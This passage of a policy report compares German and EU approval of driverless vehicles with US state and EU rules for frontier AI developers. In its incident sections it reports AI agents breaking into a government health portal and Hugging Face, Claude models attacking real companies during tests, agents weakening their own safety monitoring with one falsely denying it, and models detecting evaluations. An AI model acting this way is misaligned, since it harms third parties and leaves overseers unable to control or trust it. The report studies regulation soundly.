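where v is the difference in speed, a is how hard the vehicle can brake, b is how long the brakes take to reach full force and r is the system's reaction time. The first term is the distance needed to lose the extra speed, v²/(2a), divided by v. The ordinance sets r at 0.1 seconds. For a vehicle whose passengers all wear seat belts, a is 6 m/s² and b is 0.3 seconds. If the other car is 50 km/h slower, or 13.9 m/s, then T = 1.16 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 1.41 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 20 metres. A shuttle with standing passengers cannot brake as hard without throwing them over. Its a is only 2.4 m/s² and b is 0.12 seconds, so T is 3.05 seconds and the gap about 42 metres. If the other vehicle cuts in any closer, the automated vehicle only has to make the collision as mild as possible.

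London and Danks doubted that anyone could write performance standards for driving. The cut-in rule suggests they were too pessimistic about individual manoeuvres, though it applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The ordinance also requires the vehicle to react "appropriately" to unexpected events, but there is no formula for this. Where a formula exists, the manufacturer may depart from its values if it documents good reasons.

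The maker also does much of the work that determines what the KBA will look for.

| Part of the evidence | What the maker does | What the KBA does |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Identifies dangerous situations and rates the risks | Reviews the analysis |
| Test scenarios | Writes the catalogue | Chooses tests from it |
| Completeness of the scenarios | Supplies statistics from test drives or other driving data | Judges whether they are convincing |
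| Conditions that tests cannot reproduce | Supplies other evidence that the vehicle copes | Decides whether the evidence is enough |
| Changes after approval | Applies for permission | Decides before the maker may use them |

Suppose the maker never considered what happens when a person is trapped under the vehicle. The situation would be missing from the risk analysis, and probably from the catalogue too. An experienced examiner might notice the gap, because the KBA can ask for more information, cause faults deliberately, or take the vehicle outside its intended operating area. But the examiner would have to think of something the maker's own engineers had overlooked.

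The tests are also supposed to show that the vehicle is safer than a human-driven one. A few weeks on public roads cannot show this for fatal crashes, which are so rare that even Waymo's 200 million miles were too few. The KBA would have to rely on simulations, results for less serious events and the maker's argument that these are a good guide to fatal crashes. This is much closer to reviewing a safety case than to measuring whether a car stops within 70 metres. Ullrich and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the safety assurance methods then in use could not deal with the particular difficulties of AI. An authority cannot solve this problem by asking the maker for evidence that nobody knows how to produce.

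Approval before operation also requires people who can judge the evidence. The 2021 bill put the federal administration's costs at about €1.2 million a year, which might pay for a dozen specialists. That could be enough for a few shuttle designs, but probably not for several large fleets whose software changes every month.

Each of those changes would need approval, because the ordinance requires the KBA to approve any alteration to the vehicle before its use. The VDV, the association of German transport companies, wants to exempt software updates that only improve comfort, so that they do not trigger a new assessment of the whole system. But it is hard to know in advance which updates are harmless. Waymo's problem with school buses, for example, came from a routine release. Under the German rule, Waymo would have needed approval for that release, and an examiner might have caught the fault.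 But the repair would also have needed approval, and might then have taken longer than eight weeks.

German approval therefore relies on the maker's own risk assessment and declaration, as American certification relies on the maker's own testing. The German system is better mainly because the declaration covers how the vehicle drives, a competent reviewer reads the evidence before the vehicle carries passengers, and the maker can lose its permit for a false statement.

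### Test permits, but no operating permits

In April 2026 about 250 vehicles in Germany had KBA approval for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions. Test permits are easier to get than operating permits, and the KBA can waive many of the usual requirements. The permits normally last up to four years and can be extended by two years at a time. When a driverless function is tested, a technical supervisor must be on site and able to take control.

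The permits vary in scope. EVMagz reports that the shuttle maker Holon may test with a safety driver on ordinary roads throughout the country, but not on motorways. AutoTechInsight's *Momenta wins Germany-wide approval for Level 4 autonomous driving tests* describes another nationwide permit, for the developer Momenta to test in urban areas. The software varies less. Mobileye (2026) says its driving system is in more than 60 percent of the vehicles with valid Level 4 test permits, based on KBA data from August. Any weakness in that system could affect most of the German test fleet.

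Unusual vehicles can have trouble getting even a test permit. In a presentation on a modular vehicle called U-Shift, Fischer (2025) explained that its self-driving base had no driver's position, but the rules require someone on the spot who can override the system. He proposed first testing a version with a driver's position, while the KBA, the state authority and a technical service followed the project together. The rules for operating permits are slightly more flexible. A person must have some way of driving the vehicle, but at walking pace a remote control with a range of six metres is enough. Tesla's Cybercab would need at least such a remote control in Germany.

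In spring 2026, about 15 projects were testing automated buses and shuttles in German public transport. One in Friedrichshafen and Mannheim had just ended after 58 months, longer than the ordinance had been in force. No company had moved from a Level 4 pilot project to regular service. The KBA had not yet granted an operating permit, so nobody knew how long it would take to grant one.

The Act also required the transport ministry to evaluate the law after the end of 2023, and the KBA may collect anonymous data from test vehicles for this purpose. These data can show how often a system fails or hands over control. But as long as every vehicle runs on a test permit, an evaluation cannot show whether fully approved vehicles crash less often than human drivers.

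Volkswagen may be the first to complete the process. It began pre-series production of its driverless van, the ID. Buzz AD, in Hanover in March 2026 and planned to build about 500 that year, according to *Europe's first industrially produced roboshuttle with Mobileye technology enters pre-series production* (2026) by MOIA, Volkswagen's mobility subsidiary. DW reported that Volkswagen hoped for approval by the end of 2026 to run the vans without a safety driver in Europe and the United States, and expected this to be Europe's first Level 4 approval.

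### European approval and the limit of 1,500 vehicles

Germany wrote its law partly as a stopgap until the European Union had its own rules. The EU adopted them in August 2022, weeks after the German ordinance took effect. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 provides for type approval of the automated driving system in fully automated vehicles. It covers services within a defined area, journeys between fixed points, and automated parking. The KBA or its counterpart in another member state can grant the approval, which is valid throughout the EU.

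So far this has been possible only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. In 2022 the European Commission explained that developers worldwide had tested only a few prototypes and that the limit would let regulators gain experience. It planned to develop rules for larger series by July 2024, but the limit still applied in May 2026. NHTSA's exemption for Zoox has a similar limit of 2,500 vehicles a year.

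An EU approval replaces only part of the German procedure. Under the European regulation, the maker has to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its operating area throughout its life. Germany still requires a separate approval for the operating area. German law also still governs testing, as well as vehicles outside the EU's main categories for passengers and goods. A company that wants to sell across Europe will probably seek EU approval for the vehicle and then ask German states to approve the operating areas, so few makers may use the national operating permit. TÜV NORD's *Are things finally on the move*, from a German testing company, already describes EU type approval as the route from today's test permits to regular service.

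The states' role has been controversial from the start. Deutscher Bundestag papers show that in 2021 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, wanted the KBA to approve operating areas, but parliament left the job with state authorities. In 2024 the transport ministry published a non-binding guide to help them reach consistent decisions. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, proposes that authorities treat the guide as binding and that, in the medium term, one central body such as the KBA make the decisions. Companies would then not have to explain the same vehicle to sixteen states. The central body would still need local advice, because a state official is more likely to know, for example, that a particular junction floods every autumn.

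Other countries are moving in the same direction. Ahsan and colleagues reviewed the rules of the EU, China, Japan and Australia and found them converging on approval for a particular operational design domain, based on test scenarios and a safety case and followed by continued supervision. They doubt that the United States could copy this approach directly.

### Why Germany has so few driverless vehicles

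Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes covered 4,488 robotaxis, about eighteen times as many vehicles as Germany had approved for testing in April 2026. The German law is one possible explanation. Companies have complained about it and about the European rules, mainly because they cannot sell the same vehicle across Europe in large numbers. MOIA contrasts Europe's focus on regulation with the leaner approach of the United States and China. These companies would benefit from lighter rules, but a small market does make it harder to recover the cost of developing a driverless car.

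Experience with Level 3 cars suggests that manufacturers face obstacles beyond approval. The KBA approved Level 3 systems from Mercedes-Benz and BMW, which the companies sold as an option for about €6,000. Both companies announced in early 2026 that they were dropping the systems, a decision press reports attributed to high costs and weak demand.

California also requires permission before a driverless car may operate, yet Waymo built a large business there, which shows that companies can grow under a permit system if they have a working vehicle and enough money to wait. California's review was less technical than Germany's, so Waymo's growth there does not show that the German procedure is quick enough. Volkswagen's van reached pre-series production only in March 2026, and the KBA could hardly have approved it for regular service before it was ready.

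Judging how much the law has slowed companies down requires knowing when each applied for an operating permit, what the KBA asked for and how long it took to respond. Several complete applications left waiting for years would be good evidence against the procedure. If very few companies had applied, the reason might be unfinished technology, the expected burden of applying, or both.

Germany's record does not yet show that its law improves safety either. The country has had no driverless fleets driving past school buses or into flooded roads, mainly because it has had none in regular service. An assessment of the law should also count the lives that automated vehicles might have saved in the meantime by driving better than humans, as Frazier and Thierer would point out, though nobody knows how many there were.

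### Volkswagen's diesel engines

European approval has a long record with ordinary cars, and it includes a major failure. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test. The tests were run in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds, and the software detected them from clues such as the length of the drive and a steering wheel that hardly moved. It kept the exhaust clean enough to pass during a test but let the engine emit far more nitrogen oxides on the road, up to 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, some 8.5 million of them in Europe. The KBA, which now decides on Level 4 permits, had approved many of the models.

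American researchers and regulators, rather than any European approval authority, exposed the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads using portable instruments. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then investigated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve the next year's models, Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

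This case offers little support for self-certification, though people sometimes cite it as a victory for the American system over the European one. American carmakers certify their own brakes, but they need an emissions certificate from the EPA before they can sell a car. Volkswagen had therefore deceived approval authorities on both continents. The approval requirement also helped to end the deception, because Volkswagen could not sell its new diesel models without a certificate. A company that certified its own emissions could have cheated just as easily and would have had less to lose by continuing to deny it.

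The approval authorities' mistake was to rely on a test that the maker could predict in every detail. Developers of AI models have a similar problem when a model can detect that it is being tested. Germany's Level 4 rules are better because they require driving tests in real traffic, where nobody can script every event. But the KBA still chooses its scenarios from a catalogue that the maker wrote. A maker could exploit this without any secret software by having its engineers spend most of their time on the situations in the catalogue. The vehicle would then do better in the tests than in everyday traffic.

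The EU responded in 2018 with Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020 and is also the legal basis for the small-series approvals of driverless vehicles. Member states must now test at least one vehicle already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year. The European Commission can test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Separate rules added on-road emissions tests. European regulators thus kept approval before sale and added the kind of sample testing that NHTSA already did.

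The size of the fine also matters. At €30,000 per vehicle, a maker could face a fine of €600 million in Europe for 20,000 vehicles, far more than NHTSA's maximum of about $139 million. In the earlier example of a company that earns $15,000 per vehicle from a careless certificate, a fine on that scale would make cheating unprofitable even if the chance of detection were one half, provided the Commission were willing to impose it.

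### The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. The system is Level 2, so the driver remains responsible and Germany's Level 4 law does not apply. It still had to pass an official examination before Dutch customers could use it, whereas American customers had been using it for years while NHTSA investigated.

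The public cannot read the RDW's reasons because the authority sealed its safety review as a commercial secret at Tesla's request, according to Popa (2026) in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. The RDW may well have examined the system more thoroughly than any American agency did before release, but without the review, outsiders cannot tell which situations the RDW tested, how well drivers paid attention or which weaknesses it accepted.

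Two American crashes show why they might want to know. In October 2025 a Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live lane of a Florida freeway at night, and a lorry struck it. Later that month another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Arizona, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. The news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports in which Tesla had verified that a driver-assistance system was engaged and the car was at a standstill. In both reports Tesla had redacted all three answers that NHTSA lets companies keep confidential, including the software version, so nobody outside Tesla and the regulators can tell whether the cars were running software similar to what the RDW approved.

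The secrecy affects people well beyond the Netherlands. In early September, Popa expected an EU-wide vote on the system in October. A government that votes on extending another country's approval is relying on that country's examiners, much as NHTSA relies on a manufacturer's engineers. Examiners have less reason than the manufacturer to hide a weakness, but they can still make mistakes. The diesel fraud came to light because researchers could buy or borrow a car and measure its exhaust themselves. Anyone can still test a Tesla on the road, but a weakness that appears once in a million miles is much harder to find that way than a dirty exhaust, so independent researchers need the test results far more than they did with diesel engines.

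## What frontier AI developers must now attest, report and have audited

California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. No American statute requires a frontier AI developer to get official approval before releasing a model. California's law has applied since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although the framework and audit duties in Illinois do not begin until 2028. In the European Union, duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025.

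### Three states, one template

Illinois is the third state to use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and long passages of the three statutes match almost word for word. The statutes define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a total that includes any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

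The revenue test exempts small companies from the rules for large developers, but it also exempts well-funded companies with little revenue. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model as powerful as any on the market and earn almost nothing in its first year. It would still have to report critical incidents and publish a few facts about the model, such as its intended uses, but it would not need a safety framework or face the civil penalties, which apply only to large developers.

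AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and the risks of using its models inside the company. The framework deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model does so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

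When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. It may lawfully report that none did. It also sends the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must justify the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

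Developers attest to all of this themselves, and the law prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they comply with their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, much as a carmaker that took reasonable care is not penalized for a mistaken certificate.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This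 requirement resembles a licence, but the contents listed in the statute cover the company's identity, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may be the more important change, because it can add reporting and publication duties without a new statute.

Illinois goes furthest on verification. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise but does not need a licence. It can see unredacted versions of all the materials it reasonably needs, although the developer may require it to read them on the company's premises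 and restrict note-taking.

The auditor's report covers whether the developer substantially complied, where it materially deviated and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. State officials can also ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds. State officials could therefore see less than NHTSA, which receives robotaxi crash reports in full.

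### The European duties

The EU's AI Act applies to more models. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk" (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in this group, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can designate other models based on factors such as their autonomy and how many businesses use them.

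Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against attack. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply. A developer that signs the Code writes a framework, sets and justifies an acceptable level of risk, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. In most cases it must also have outside evaluators test the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta declined. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way.

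The four regimes compare as follows in December 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations or designated by the Commission |
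| What the developer declares | Its framework, and summaries of risk assessments at release | Same, plus ownership and contacts | Same as New York | That it has evaluated the model and mitigated its risks; signatories of the Code also file a framework and model reports |
| Against what criterion | Its own framework | Its own framework | Its own framework | A general duty to mitigate systemic risk; under the Code, risk limits that the developer sets and justifies |
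| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as New York | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Who verifies | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | An independent auditor, every year | The AI Office may evaluate a model; outside evaluators in most cases under the Code |
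| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody under this law | Nobody on safety grounds | Nobody on safety grounds | The Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing |

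### The developer writes the rule it must follow

The three state laws mostly require a developer to keep its own promises. Suppose company A promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will spend four weeks attacking the safeguards of any model that scores above 60 percent on a test of dangerous virology. Company B promises only to "consider appropriate external input". Both companies then build a model that scores 70 percent. A breaks the law if it gives the laboratory only three weeks, while B probably complies even if it releases its model with no outside testing.

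Publication limits this problem somewhat, because customers, journalists and legislators can read both frameworks and ask why B's is so vague. But the company that makes the more precise promise still takes on more legal risk. New York's demand for detail should help if the new office challenges vague frameworks. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the state laws necessary steps but points out that they do not guarantee an adequate framework. A US carmaker, by contrast, cannot choose the braking standard it must meet, because NHTSA wrote the 70-metre limit.

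A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. Read literally, this lets A drop the four-week test, release the model the next day and publish the change and its justification a month later. But a court might well hold A to the old version until the new one is published, since the law requires a developer to comply with the framework it has published.

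ARI distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its framework and checking whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit mainly covers the first. An auditor would find A's missing week but would have little basis for failing B. The law firm Cooley (2026) still considers the audit a significant change, because a developer will have to demonstrate that its processes work as intended. The auditor will have the internal records needed to check this. A reported deviation would also give the state's attorney general evidence for a penalty, because a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation.

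In the EU, B could comply with its own framework and still breach its duty to mitigate systemic risk, which applies whatever the framework contains. The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself and ask for stronger safeguards. The European regime therefore goes beyond self-attestation. But officials would need to decide how much protection is enough without a written pass mark. Germany's KBA faces the same difficulty with driving software.

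The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer just above the $500 million threshold earns $1 million in about 18 hours. In the EU, a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million.

Ordinary negligence law may matter more than either state's penalty. The three statutes leave a developer's other legal duties in place, and Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts can find a company negligent even when it follows common practice. In 1932, for example, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver aboard, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. B's vague framework might likewise fail to protect B in court, even if every competitor had a similar one. A victim would still have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the harm, which is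 difficult when few people outside the company understand the model.

### Which incidents reach the authorities

All three states require reports of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
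4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the fourth item allows for a warning before anyone gets hurt. Under the first item, stealing a dangerous model's weights is not a critical safety incident if no one is injured, even though the theft may be impossible to reverse.

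Several events in 2026 show how narrow this definition is. In June an agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.) The government heard about the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

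California probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident, so the delay of about three months probably did not violate the state's 15-day rule. The minor effects were far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a breach of somebody else's portal is not deception of the developer. If the incident had been reportable, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to inform Australia unless somebody's life was in imminent danger. The European definition of a serious incident is wider and includes violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a similar breach of European health records might well count.

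By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI often published them months after the event, but the state laws do not require developers to publish such cases at all. Incident reports go to state officials and are exempt from public records requests. California will publish only anonymised totals, in yearly reports starting in 2027. As with carmakers' crash reports, counts of published cases cannot be used to rank companies, since a developer that has published none may monitor its agents less closely.

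On 20 October OpenAI described two cases that come closer to the fourth item. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Whether such a case must be reported depends on whether the agent used deception to get round the monitoring and whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge both questions, and it has an obvious reason to prefer the milder reading of its own product's behaviour.

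A developer also has to notice an incident before it can report it. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how outside testers, whom OpenAI had given deep access, found gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal agents.

Employees could fill some of these gaps. The California and Illinois laws forbid developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report serious dangers or violations, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these provisions cover only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. If news of an incident spread through an AI developer as widely as it did at Cruise, many of the engineers who knew would have to rely on older, more general whistleblower laws.

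California has meanwhile sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The suit, filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation is unproven, but it concerns the question that SB 53 leaves to the developer: whether the safeguards were good enough. SB 53 preserves duties under other laws, so the state can sue over more than false statements and failures to follow a framework. If California wins, judges may start to set the minimum standard that the legislature left out, though only case by case and after something has gone wrong.

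### The federal bills

Congress has been considering whether to replace the state laws with a national one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the draft would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo some form of third-party audit, and would protect whistleblowers. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269 page Great American AI Act* (2026).

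The draft's override of state laws drew most of the criticism. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that Congress would take away the states' tools and rely on federal testing and oversight that did not yet exist. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good.

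On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Depending on the developer's size, the bill would require measures including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language on containing AI systems and for a committee session in September to work on the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In October the bill was still before Congress.

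By then Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating its own draft bill. Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the draft the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine developers' models. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

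The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model, making its own detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would defer to neither the department nor the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

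ARI's blueprint would let senior officials halt a dangerous activity at once, before going to court, but the halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If officials were wrong, the developer might lose a few days of business. Under Anthropic's procedure, which puts the court hearing first, an error or delay in court could leave a dangerous model in use. But that hearing does protect developers from a government that acts for political reasons. Hashim thinks fear of such a government shaped the draft, because the administration had already targeted Anthropic.

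Critics also objected that the evaluators could certify their own competence. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had reviewed the earlier federal draft, expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. His worry is reasonable and partly applies to Illinois, where auditors need no licence. Illinois does at least require them to follow accepted auditing standards and makes the developer publish the report. In ARI's blueprint, government examiners would do the audits at first. Accredited private firms could join them later, and developers would pay those firms through a fund run by the regulator. Unlike in Ball's proposal, a good result would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

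Anthropic's draft would add a power to block a model, which none of the three state laws contains. Calvin nevertheless argued that the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier AI, but Hashim reports that only Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A state that won a case like California's against OpenAI might then be unable to have the model suspended. The draft also would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so Congress would have to pass another law whenever the rules became outdated. Hashim does consider its provisions on security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

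Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the draft put ideas Anthropic had promoted for months into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and did not include everything the company wanted to become law. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepted that nobody circulates an ideal bill, but answered that circulating a bill shows what a company is asking for. Cimino also offered little defense of the court procedure, although critics had objected to it as strongly as to the wording on state laws.

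### Whether the administration already holds back releases

ARI claims in its blueprint that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the United States already has a form of approval before release, but without a statute or a published standard.

Public evidence does not yet establish ARI's claim that the administration held back a model. President Trump signed an executive order in early June that set up federal reviews of frontier models, but Your AI Reference, citing the news site FedScoop, describes the reviews as voluntary. Bullock saw a marked change in the administration's attitude after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. Officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months before that. The order and the change in attitude make government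 intervention more plausible, but ARI does not name the model, the agency that held it back or a source for the claim.

A voluntary review could still delay a release. A developer that wants government contracts, or fears retaliation, may wait if reviewers ask, much as robotaxi companies may heed NHTSA's informal requests. The developer would then have no written test to pass and no decision to challenge in court, and the public might never learn that anyone had asked. A letter from an agency, or a developer's statement naming the model and the date, would be much better evidence than anything ARI offers.

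## Where the vehicle comparison holds for general-purpose AI and where it fails

States can supervise automated vehicles as they do partly because a car drives in a known place, people can count its crashes, and a serious crash usually brings the police. General-purpose AI mostly lacks these features, though a developer can take a model out of service faster than a carmaker can repair a fleet.

### Operating conditions without a map

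Waymo can keep its cars off freeways, and a German authority can approve a shuttle for a single route. A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary on its use, because customers give it tasks that its developer never listed.

Driving can be unpredictable even within a mapped area. Cummings notes in IEEE Spectrum that a self-driving car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the sun has moved. A language model's reply can similarly change when the user reorders the words of a request. In both fields, developers test a sample of situations and have to argue that the system will behave similarly in the rest. A vehicle's operational design domain greatly reduces the number of situations that argument must cover. A general-purpose model has no such domain, so it needs some substitute.

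Kierans and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act calls some systems "high-risk" because of what people use them for, such as assessing job applicants, but places general-purpose models in the "systemic risk" group because of what they can do. Those abilities can appear during training, before anyone has chosen a use.

Attesting for each use works well for narrow products. A company that sells hospitals a tool for summarising patient notes can test it on thousands of notes, state which wards and languages it covers, and block other requests. This is similar to London and Danks's truck on its fixed route. But the company's attestation would cover only its own tool, not the underlying model, which a criminal could use through an account with the model's developer without declaring a purpose.

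Attesting capability by capability suits catastrophic risk better, because a model that cannot help design a biological weapon cannot do so in any use, foreseen or not. But a low test score does not prove that a model lacks the ability. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to attest to the safeguards around it instead, which brings back the problem of operating conditions.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents from that year in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, so the exercise had no stated domain. As is normal in such tests,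 the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, so a certificate for the released product would not have covered them.

Written limits might have helped with Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so much less often when researchers reran the test with clues that the attack was unauthorised. Similar changes had less effect on Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. The nearest thing to a robotaxi's boundary for an AI agent is therefore a technical limit on what it can reach, which an inspector can check more easily than how the model will interpret an instruction.

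### How little a clean record proves

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, began with the most favourable case, in which the cars never kill anyone. If the chance of a death in any one mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p, the fleet must drive so far that cars with that rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

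(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

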